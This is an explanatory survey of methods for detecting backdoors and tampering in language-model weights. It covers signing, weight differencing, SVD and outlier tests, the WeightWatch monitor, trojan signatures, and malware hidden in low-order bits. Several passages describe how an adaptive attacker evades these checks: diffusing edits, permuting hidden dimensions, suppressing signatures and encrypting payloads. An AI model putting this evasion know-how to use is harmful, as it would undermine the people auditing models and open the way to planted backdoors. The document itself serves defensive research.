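Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. Its clearest success at decompiling involves a network that was never trained. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could write the weights of small networks directly. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment with the video game Breakout. They then tried the reverse, giving the network's weights and the rules of the game to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asking each to translate the network into Python without running it.

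Both programs are real decompilations of the network by a strict test. They matched the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. They also show the same mechanism, in which two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

However, the network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000, which made the neurons behave like switches. A network trained on games in the normal way uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues achieved exact decompilation only on networks that language models had written, so the experiment shows that a program can be recovered from weights if it was deliberately written into them. Weights that learned a backdoor from poisoned training data may not contain a recoverable program.

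t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that in ordinary trained networks, even a simple function may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may serve several features. Researchers call the second effect superposition, and the three-neuron example has a small amount of it. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by training a model with far fewer connections, which makes its workings easier to follow. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the model is at most as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018. This approach also can't help a buyer whose supplier trained the model in the usual way.

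*Parameter decomposition*, the approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), aims to split an existing network's computation into small pieces that people can understand separately and then combine into an account of the whole. It makes fewer assumptions than other popular methods about what form the pieces will take. The approach is similar to decompilation, but it is still a research method, and an auditor could not apply it to just any downloaded model.

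An interpretation of a network is also harder to check than decompiled code. A programmer can compile decompiled code and see whether it behaves like the original. An interpretation is often a looser description, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid one. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists evaluating claims better and scaling the methods to the largest models as open problems. Checking matters for a security audit because an explanation that is right about 99.9% of a model's behaviour could still leave out a backdoor.

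### Can language models read weights directly?

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) also summarises results from Takehi and colleagues, who gave Astra the weights of four game-playing networks as plain text. Astra named the right game each time. It did worse on a test closer to a security audit, in which it had to tell which of two versions of a small language model had learned to flatter users by agreeing with them. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could run the models on its own prompts and inspect their attention patterns.

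The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the networks in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Size is a serious obstacle. In Kundu's most compact formats, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so SmolLM2-360M's weights would fill roughly 940 million tokens, and a language model could read only samples of them.

Later tests suggest that the models infer less from the weights than their correct answers imply. Goworek and colleagues confirmed the game result and found that accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so Astra does use them. But in these networks each first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the game board, and a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action whacks a mole, and a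 backdoor is a hidden rule of this kind.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows that a language model can give familiar answers when it cannot work out the correct ones from the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, and correctly separated its outputs for vehicles from those for animals. After Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". These were mostly single runs, so they don't show how common the problem is.

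Kundu's repetition with Claude gave similarly mixed results. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs where it was asked which language a model had learned, although the models had learned Python, romanised Japanese and English. But it identified the flattering model from the weights in all six runs, which Astra had failed to do. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and let Claude analyse the weights with Python. The flattery was also always on, unlike a backdoor.

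A specially trained model can read weights more systematically, but so far only in tiny networks. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to predict the output of transformers with about 2,000 weights. It could not learn to combine several steps of the calculation at once. Its accuracy on one block of the network stayed at 45%, the same as a shortcut that ignored the block's weights. When the model did one multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest, accuracy on new transformers reached 99%. A version trained to spot anomalies caught 94% of one type of backdoored model, but wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones.

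Reading the weights may not be the best use of a capable language model. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the language model Astra used a calculator to audit medical prediction networks of up to 38,401 weights. It found the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and did about as well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions. That result probably wouldn't extend to a text trigger, because ordinary queries would almost never contain it.

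Goworek and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models with real backdoors. They trained two models of 190 million weights, one of which produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword, and told Astra that one was poisoned. Astra could open the weights as text but could not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added through a little extra training at the end, it was right in seven of ten runs, a result that guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. With pairs of adapters, one harmless and one backdoored, it did no better than chance.

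Astra never found a trigger in these tests. In the ten successful runs, it misidentified some rare tokens that only the poisoned model had learned to use as the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the attack drew from the whole vocabulary. Astra had detected a real difference between the two models, and it would have had much less evidence without the clean one for comparison.

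## Comparing a suspect model's weights with a reference

Anyone with a trusted copy of a model can find out whether a downloaded checkpoint differs from it, and where. Telling whether the difference is harmful is much harder, especially when the supplier describes the model as a fine-tune.

### Hashes and signatures

The quickest way to compare two model files is by their hashes, short fingerprints also called digests. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character digest, and changing one weight in a 724 MB checkpoint gives a completely different one. If a downloaded file and the reference model have the same digest, the files are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

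A digest mismatch shows only that the two files differ. The weights may still be identical, because saving them in another format or editing a note in the file's header also changes the digest. If the weights did change, the mismatch doesn't show whether one changed or all of them. An auditor can rule out the harmless causes by hashing each tensor's values separately, which also shows which tensors differ.

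The reference digest has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace the model file can often replace the digest displayed next to it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious model is no evidence that the model behaves well.

Digital signatures deal with this problem. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a software signing system that works this way. Publishers who use Sigstore don't need to guard a permanent key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, they prove their identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receive a short-lived certificate. A public log records who signed the file, but not which website distributed it.

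The OpenSSF Model Signing specification covers a whole model by signing the hashes of the files in its folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signature at download is still a manual step. Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that if the signature covers just the weights, an attacker can still alter the templates and metadata without invalidating it. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this.

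A signature is particularly useful for checking copies. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a registry's own security controls don't automatically protect files that pass through mirrors, company proxies or offline transfers. The recipient of such a file can still check its signature.

An authentic checkpoint may nevertheless be harmful. A reputable developer might, for instance, unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign the result.

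### What subtraction measures

If the digests differ, the next step is to calculate the weight difference:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If a weight is 0.034 in the suspect model and 0.031 in the reference, the difference is 0.003. An unchanged weight gives a difference of exactly zero, provided both files use the same precision. The tensors must also have the same shapes, with their neurons in the same order, or the subtraction will pair unrelated numbers.

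For SmolLM2-360M this produces about 362 million differences, so an auditor needs summaries. The simplest is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Calculating it for each tensor shows where the weights changed most. But the norm can't distinguish a few large changes from many small ones. For example, one change of 0.1 and 10,000 changes of 0.001 both have a norm of 0.1.

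Singular value decomposition, or SVD, shows what the changes do together. It writes ΔW as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. The layer's input is a list of numbers, and the more strongly it points along v, the more of u the change adds to the output.

A 2×2 ΔW might have rows (0.048, 0.036) and (0.064, 0.048). All four weights have changed, but the change has only one part, with σ = 0.1, v = (0.8, 0.6) and u = (0.6, 0.8). An input of (0.8, 0.6) shifts the output by (0.06, 0.08), while an input of (0.6, −0.8), at right angles to v, doesn't shift it. A backdoor could work this way if the trigger pointed along v and ordinary text rarely did.

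Distribution distances compare the overall spread of weight values and ignore each weight's position. For any value x, each model has some share of its weights at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two models' shares at any x. It is 0 when the two sets of values are identical and at most 1. It doesn't require matching individual weights, but it discards most of the information in the reference. For example, shuffling every weight in a tensor would destroy the model without changing the KS distance.

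### A small edit to Phi-2

For Neural Sentinel, a project published in November 2026, Tanveer edited copies of several language models so that a trigger would produce a chosen text, then tested ways of detecting the edits. The edited copy of Phi-2 differs from the original in 6,092 of its 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. On eight reference prompts, both versions gave the highest probability to the same next token at every position tested.

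Changing one value out of n can move the share of weights below any point by at most 1/n. The KS distance between the two versions of Phi-2 is therefore at most 6,092 divided by 2,779,683,840, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual 5% significance threshold for two samples of n values each is about 1.36 × √(2/n), or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ here. An attacker could change 100,000 values without reaching it.

Testing one tensor at a time makes a small edit easier to see. All the changes are in two tensors, the embedding, which converts tokens into numbers, and the output projection, which gives each possible next token a score. In Phi-2, each has 51,200 rows of 2,560 numbers. Even if one of them contained every change, the test would still miss the edit:

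| Comparison | Values in each sample | Largest possible KS distance | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,779,683,840 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One tensor with all 6,092 changes | 131,072,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The threshold assumes two independent samples, each made up of independent draws. A checkpoint and its edited copy are far from independent because they share almost every value, and training makes the weights within a model depend on one another. The threshold is therefore only a rough guide, and a result below it is no evidence that the model is clean. The upper limits on the distance don't depend on independence.

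Subtracting the reference weights from the suspect model's weights finds all 6,092 changes immediately. If the supplier claims the file is an exact copy at the same precision, there should be no changes, so the auditor doesn't need a statistical test.

Tanveer also tested two ways of picking out unusual changes. One calculates the norm of each row of ΔW, converts it to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average row), and flags scores above 3. In Phi-2, it flagged three rows, at least one in each modified tensor, and the highest score was 226.27. The three rows hold 7,680 numbers in total, so they may well contain all the changes.

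If exactly one of n rows differs, the formula gives √(n − 1), however small the change. For 51,200 rows that is 226.27, the score Tanveer reports. This score shows that the change was extremely concentrated, which is unusual for training, but not that it was large or harmful.

The other check uses SVD to look for a change dominated by a few directions. It flagged only one of the two modified tensors. That is enough to prompt an investigation, but an auditor who relied on this check to locate the edit would have missed the other tensor.

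Both checks detect that weights were edited, not whether a backdoor works. The edited versions of Gemma-2, Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-R1 had maximum z-scores between 92 and 105, although none produced the intended text when Tanveer tested the saved copies.

An attacker who knows about the checks might spread the edit over more rows or limit each row's z-score. Tanveer completed nine such attempts, and none produced the intended text. This suggests that these restrictions make the attack harder, but nine attempts don't rule out success by a more patient attacker or with a different method.

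### Why legitimate fine-tunes also raise alarms

The Phi-2 edit is easy to spot because everything else in the file is unchanged, but a legitimate fine-tune can change nearly all the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after different kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. In a model with 8 billion weights, that means around 7 billion changes, and counting them would not reveal 6,092 malicious ones.

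Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or preferences, changed far fewer weights. Between 68.5% and 96% stayed the same, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Even the smallest share that changed, 4%, would be 320 million weights in an 8-billion-weight model. The changes were spread over nearly all the layers and matrices, so an auditor can't account for legitimate training by checking only a few places.

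SVD doesn't give a simple rule either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning used more than 99% of the available directions, though not necessarily with equal strength. A harmless adapter with an inner dimension of 8 can change each matrix in at most eight directions. A check that treats concentrated changes as suspicious would therefore tend to flag ordinary adapters.

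Tanveer trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B on poisoned data and another on harmless data, using the same adapter settings. Both differed from the original in 196 tensors. The maximum z-score was 14.64 for the backdoored model and 14.08 for the harmless one, so the weight check, which uses a threshold of 3, flagged both. This is a single pair, and the backdoored model had about twice as many training examples, but it shows that this threshold can't separate malicious from harmless training.

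Training settings also affect ΔW. A higher learning rate makes training take larger steps and generally produces a larger ΔW, so detectors have to allow for the learning rate. The two false alarms in Khilar's test came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual rate, and rescaling every model's ΔW to a norm typical of clean models removed both.

Whether a weight change is suspicious depends on what the supplier claims. Any changed weight contradicts a claim that the file is an exact copy, and changes outside a few layers contradict a claim that training affected only those layers. But an attacker can avoid both contradictions by describing the model as a full fine-tune. The auditor then has to interpret the weight difference ΔW, for example by working out which tokens it affects, instead of just measuring it.

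### Using weight differences as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, interpret ΔW by looking for the behaviours that fine-tuning added. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the weights to choose what to monitor while the model runs. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model from the fine-tune for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the layer's results into the model's running internal state.
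2. Apply SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, making 40 for each layer.
3. Run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the internal state and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Record the highest and lowest values.
4. When the model is in use, flag any input that goes outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

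Suppose the internal state's similarity to one direction stays between −0.10 and 0.15 in ordinary conversations. If a hidden trigger makes the altered weights push the state strongly along that direction, the similarity might jump to 0.40, and the monitor would flag the input. The operator doesn't need an example of the trigger, because the direction comes from the weights. Methods that learn directions from internal states alone usually need some triggered examples in their data.

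The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary inputs. If a new input resembles the earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value among n inputs on any one direction, and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, that limit is 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, covering nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. False alarms were below 1% on ordinary conversations, which came from a set of 50,000 public ones, and on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions.

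In the ninth result, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, although the paper's summary gives the range as 93% to 100%. The model had three alternative triggers, "BadMagic", "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think detection was lower because "2024" and "OpenAI" often appear in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with rarer trigger words, detection rose only to 70%, so common words may not be the whole explanation.

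The method also detects behaviours other than backdoors, though less consistently. On three models trained to forget certain information or suppress harmful content, it flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about the affected topics.

Most of these results are for a monitor that runs while a model is in use, so it can't reveal a trigger until someone types it. There may still be time to block the answer, because the monitor often flags the prompt before the model replies. But the monitor then widens its normal range, so the same trigger may pass the next time unless the operator acts on the first alarm. If the trigger already appears in the conversations used to set the ranges, the monitor may not flag it even the first time.

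Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method as a pre-release audit. They ran three well-known chat models on a million conversations and examined the conversations with the most extreme similarities. Several directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 seemed to concern emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 25 of 50 suitable answers, compared with 13 for OLMo and 3 for Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the directions can correspond to real effects of fine-tuning. Like ordinary testing, however, the audit can miss backdoors because it only finds behaviours that appear in the conversations used.

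An attacker who knows the method can reorder the model's hidden dimensions without changing its behaviour. Subtracting the reference weights then gives a meaningless difference, ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large norm of ΔW would reveal the manipulation, but the operator would still have to restore the original order before using the monitor. They say the method is not robust against an adaptive attacker.

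### Compromised, quantised and merged models

All these comparisons require a clean reference. If a base model already contains a backdoor and someone fine-tunes it harmlessly, the backdoor's weights are in both checkpoints and largely cancel in the subtraction, so ΔW shows mostly the harmless training.

One way to check a reference is to repeat part of its training. In *PoTS* (2025), a developer supplies the weights before and after a training step, along with the full training recipe, including the data, random seeds and settings. An auditor repeats the step for selected layers and measures the distance between the two results. If the developer followed the recipe, the results should differ only negligibly, apart from hardware rounding. This could help a large customer that can insist on seeing the training data, but someone who downloads a finished model normally has neither the recipe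 nor the intermediate weights.

Quantisation makes comparison harder even when nobody has tampered with the model. It shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, often as one of 16 levels. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.031 becomes 0.03, and subtracting the original leaves −0.001. Nearly every weight is rounded like this, so the rounding errors can hide a small malicious change. A fair comparison uses a copy of the reference quantised in exactly the same way as the suspect.

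Rebuilding a quantised model file exactly is rarely straightforward. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 that contained weights recorded everything needed to rebuild the file exactly, partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler and its settings.

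A rebuild is sometimes possible even when a record is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their main inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied the compiler's floating-point setting and, for some models, a more detailed quantisation recipe, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary x86 processors. A different digest can therefore come from a different compiler setting rather than an attack.

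Statistical tests can only partly replace an exact match. Liu and Tsai found that small changes to at most about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation between honest builds. Their tests missed an edit aimed at the embedding, one of the tensors that changed in Tanveer's Phi-2. A publisher's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover the quantised file. Even an exact rebuild shows only that the quantisation was honest, so the source weights could still contain a backdoor.

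Merged models raise a similar problem. Merging combines several fine-tunes into one model, often by averaging their weights. Suppose a developer averages A and B, two fine-tunes of the same base model. Subtracting the base from the merged model leaves half of A's changes plus half of B's, so if only B has a backdoor, the changes that create it are halved and mixed with A's. An auditor who has A, B and the merging recipe can repeat the merge and compare the result with the suspect model. An auditor who has only the base model for reference has no general way to separate A's changes from B's.

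Merging a single adapter into its base is easier to check. If the adapter had an inner dimension of 8, each matrix's ΔW should have at most eight substantial singular values, and the rest should be rounding error. A ninth large value would mean that something other than the adapter had changed the weights. This check can't show whether the adapter itself is safe.

### When there is no reference

Sometimes the original was never public, or the supplier doesn't say which model the suspect comes from. Lineage tools can help identify the base model. Tanveer describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares metadata, tokenizers and fingerprints calculated from the weights. A correct match gives the auditor reference weights to subtract from the suspect's, but it establishes only where the model came from, not that it is safe.

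Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying SVD to the fine-tune's own weights, without a base model. On five backdoored models for which the normal method flagged at least 99% of triggered conversations, this version flagged 100% for two models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last. False alarms rose to around 10%, so it did no better than guessing on the last model. The strongest directions in the full weights may mostly reflect the base model's original training instead of the fine-tune.

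Analysts can also look for unusual values within the suspect model itself. Reese and colleagues list simple features for this, such as each tensor's minimum, maximum, average and singular values. But Tanveer's row z-scores require a reference, because they measure changes from it.

Tanveer's scanner can instead run the suspect model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and examines the answers for suspicious actions, such as a request to open a program. Tanveer tried it on 22 models, mostly without a reference:

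| Actual status | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdicts are useful because they come with evidence. For one altered Llama model, the scanner found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator, which an investigator could check directly. The "suspicious" verdict is nearly useless because the scanner gave it to every clean model and to the backdoored one it missed, so a company that rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all 22.

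These figures probably overstate how well the scanner would do on new models. Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using models from the same collection, and some of the backdoored ones are variants of each other. The "backdoored" verdict also depends on finding a suspicious action in the model's output. A model that merely named the wrong capital of Peru would probably not get that verdict, even if the scanner tried the right trigger.

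## Searching for outlier parameters and hidden data

An auditor without a reference model can still compare a suspect model's weights with one another. An outlier test flags values far from the rest because a backdoor may have produced them. These tests are fast and need no training data, but clean models also have outliers.

### Two ways to score an outlier

For a value x, the z-score that Tanveer used is:

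z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Tanveer's threshold of 3 is a common one, usually applied in both directions. The main alternative uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

robust score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor of 0.6745 puts the two scores on the same scale when the values follow a normal distribution. A common threshold for the robust score is 3.5.

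The value x can be a single weight or a summary of several, such as the norm of a row or of all the weights leading into one neuron. In a classifier, it can also be the average weight in the final layer's row for one output class. Suppose a classifier with eight classes has these row averages:

−0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0, 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.011

The last value looks suspicious, but its z-score is only 2.46. A threshold of 3 cannot flag any of these values, because the highest possible z-score among eight values is √7, or about 2.65. An extreme value increases the standard deviation and so reduces its own z-score. It has much less effect on the median and the MAD, which are 0 and 0.0015 here and give the last value a robust score of 4.9.

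Single weights have the opposite problem, because there are so many that some will exceed a threshold by chance. In a matrix of 960 by 2,560 weights, about 6,600 would have z-scores beyond ±3 even if the values followed a normal distribution. Under the same assumption, a threshold of ±6 would produce, on average, less than one false alarm in all of SmolLM2-360M, but real weights often include much more extreme values.

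### Trojan signatures in image classifiers

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) explain why a backdoor might leave an outlier among the output classes. They studied image classifiers with a backdoor that makes the model assign any image containing the trigger to one target class. The team later worked on this approach in the TrojAI programme.

The last layer of such a classifier receives a list of features, f, and multiplies it by one row of weights for each class to get that class's score. For each training image, training changes row i by:

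η × (yᵢ − pᵢ) × f

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the image has label i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the model currently gives class i. Suppose the target class is "speed limit" and the model assigns a 0.1 probability to that class for an image of a stop sign. With its correct label, the image subtracts 0.1ηf from the "speed limit" row. If the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label to "speed limit", and the probability is still 0.1, the image adds 0.9ηf instead.

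An ordinary row receives positive additions only from images of its own class, while the target row also receives them from poisoned images of every other class. Most image classifiers compute their features with a max(0, …) function, so the features are never negative and these additions tend to raise the target row's average.

Fields and colleagues look for this with Dixon's Q-test, which is designed to find a single outlier in a small sample:

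Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

In the eight-class example, Q is 0.009 / 0.014, or 0.64. For eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The test also identifies the likely target class, but not the trigger.

They tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. Some of the triggers were small coloured polygons and others were Instagram-style filters over the whole image. Changing the threshold trades missed backdoors against false alarms:

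| Trigger | Backdoored models missed | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Polygon | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Polygon | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Filter | 4.7% | 44.6% |
| Filter | 9.3% | 24.3% |
| Filter | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| Filter | 19.7% | 4.0% |

The paper's main result, 98% detection with under 4% false positives, applies only to the polygon triggers. For the filters, the miss rate at 9% false positives is 2% in the text but 16.3% in the table. The table is probably right, since its other rows fit the same pattern. Even the false-positive rate for polygon triggers would be too high for screening a public hub, since it would produce about 38 false alarms for every 1,000 clean models.

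The results were clearer when all the models shared one architecture. Q-values completely separated 40 backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs from 20 clean ones. However, these attacks poisoned 10% to 50% of the training data, and in the TrojAI models Q tended to rise with the share of poisoned data.

The test also missed an attack on a model that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target row's average and lowered the other rows' averages, but the target row's average started unusually low and the change was too small to make it an outlier. Fields and colleagues could see the shift only by comparing the model with a clean version.

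Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, and suggest setting the threshold with a large collection of clean and backdoored models. An auditor would then need many similar models instead of a clean copy of the suspect model.

An adaptive attacker can suppress the signature. Fields and colleagues trained traffic-sign models with a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average, which brought the target row into line with the others. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The drop in accuracy would help only a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect. The penalty also left an unnatural cluster of small negative weights in the target row. Fields and colleagues consider this a new, easily visible signature, but an attacker who knew about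 it might be able to suppress it too.

### No signature in language models of code

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same shift in nine language models trained on program code and fine-tuned for two yes-or-no tasks, finding security defects and recognising copied code. The attacker had poisoned 2% to 5% of the training examples. One trigger, a line of code that does nothing, such as a check that always passes, made the model call vulnerable code safe or report copied code where there was none.

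The backdoors mostly worked well, with an attack success rate of at least 97% for every model on the copied-code task. But plots of the final layer's weights showed no shift between the target class and the other class. Hussain and colleagues then froze the rest of the network and trained only the final layer, which should have concentrated the backdoor there. They still found no major shift, including in four models with attack success rates above 60%.

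They suggest that a larger model can spread the backdoor over more weights, and that a subtle trigger may need only tiny changes. Another possible reason is that the final layer in many language models receives both negative and positive features, so adding them to a row does not necessarily raise its average. They compared plots by eye instead of measuring a detection rate. Dixon's test would not have helped, because Q is always 1 when there are only two classes.

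The method fits a general-purpose language model even less well. SmolLM2's final layer has a row for each of its 49,152 tokens. Khilar's payload, agreeing with whatever the user suggests, doesn't target any single token, so there is no obvious reason for one row to become an outlier. Reese and colleagues similarly report that weight analysis in general worked best in TrojAI on smaller models, while the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large ones.

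### Extreme weights that clean models need

Large language models contain extreme values even when nobody has tampered with them. Researchers first noticed this in activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model runs. In large models, a few positions in the internal state, known as outlier features, have far larger values than the rest. Compressing these values too coarsely damages the model.

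Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced some of the largest activations to single weights. They set one weight in Llama-7B to zero and measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They then restored that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others instead:

| Version of Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on standard tests |
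|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| One "super weight" removed | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| The 7,000 largest other weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The super weight is in an early layer's down projection, the matrix that writes the layer's results back into the internal state. It multiplies an already large input and produces an enormous activation that persists through the rest of the network. One effect is to lower the probabilities of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

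Yu and colleagues found super weights in several model families, with at most six in any model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports a similar concentration among neurons. Disabling 3 to 10 neurons destroyed a model's language ability, and almost all of these neurons were in down projections.

However, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The 7,000 weights that hardly mattered in Llama-7B included some larger than the super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. But in five other models, removing weights selected by size alone had no measurable effect.

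The same seems to be true of weight differences. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions that an adapter had changed most, then kept them fixed during training. Accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training.

A scanner that flags any extreme weight would therefore raise false alarms on popular clean models. Raising the threshold above their natural outliers would avoid this, but the scanner would then miss any malicious change below the new threshold. An auditor could ignore known super weights, since Yu and colleagues published their positions and found that these stayed the same after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), at least in the models they checked. This would remove some false alarms, but the auditor would have to know which base model the suspect model came from, and the list doesn't cover the thousands of other large weights.

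A backdoor does not have to produce extreme values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* that edits can be confined to 0.0005% of a model's weights or spread thinly across a matrix, so they can be too small or too diffuse for simple statistics to detect.

### Data hidden in the low-order bits

Weights can also carry data unrelated to the model's behaviour. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography, and an attacker can use it to get a malicious program past antivirus software. The usual method overwrites the least significant bits of the weights, the binary equivalent of the last decimal places.

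Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, explain how this works with 32-bit numbers. One bit stores the sign, eight set the approximate size and the other 23 store the fraction, which gives the exact value. For a weight of 0.031, the effect of overwriting part of the fraction is:

| Low bits overwritten | Largest possible change to the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 |
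| 8 | 0.0000005, or 0.0015% |
| 16 | 0.00012, or 0.4% |
| 23 | Any value from about 0.016 to 0.031 |

A model stays accurate when the low bits of its weights are overwritten because it doesn't need the weights to be that precise. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) confirmed this by overwriting the low bits of all the weights in various layers, without working out which ones mattered. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), setting the lowest bits to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.02% in all 104 configurations tested.

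The low bits of a model's weights can hold a lot of hidden data. Using eight bits per weight, a 32-bit copy of SmolLM2-360M could hold about 362 MB. The published file uses 16 bits per weight and has less precision to spare, but one bit per weight would still hold 45 MB. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment, EvilModel, that hid 36.9 MB of malware in a network by replacing whole weights that had little effect on the results. This lowered accuracy by about 1%. A later version used the low bits and filled slightly more than 48% of the model with malware.

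### How well detection works

A simple statistical test counts the ones among the lowest bits of the weights. If those bits are random, a million of them should contain about 500,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 500. A hidden program with 45% ones would give 450,000, which is 100 standard deviations too few. But encrypted data has about as many ones as zeros, so an attacker could easily defeat this test by encrypting the program. The test works better on a checkpoint converted from bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, to 32 bits. The lowest 16 bits of every weight should then be zero, so any data hidden there would be obvious.

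Gilkarov and Dubin tested more elaborate detectors on small image classifiers trained on four datasets. They made an attacked copy of each model by overwriting a chosen number of low bits in every weight with malware. One detector used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the weights of normal models, on the theory that it would rebuild altered weights less accurately. A classifier then learned to separate clean from attacked models by the size of the error. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best-performing type of classifier achieved this accuracy:

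| Low bits overwritten | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 85% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 22 | 61% | 79% | 66% | 82% |
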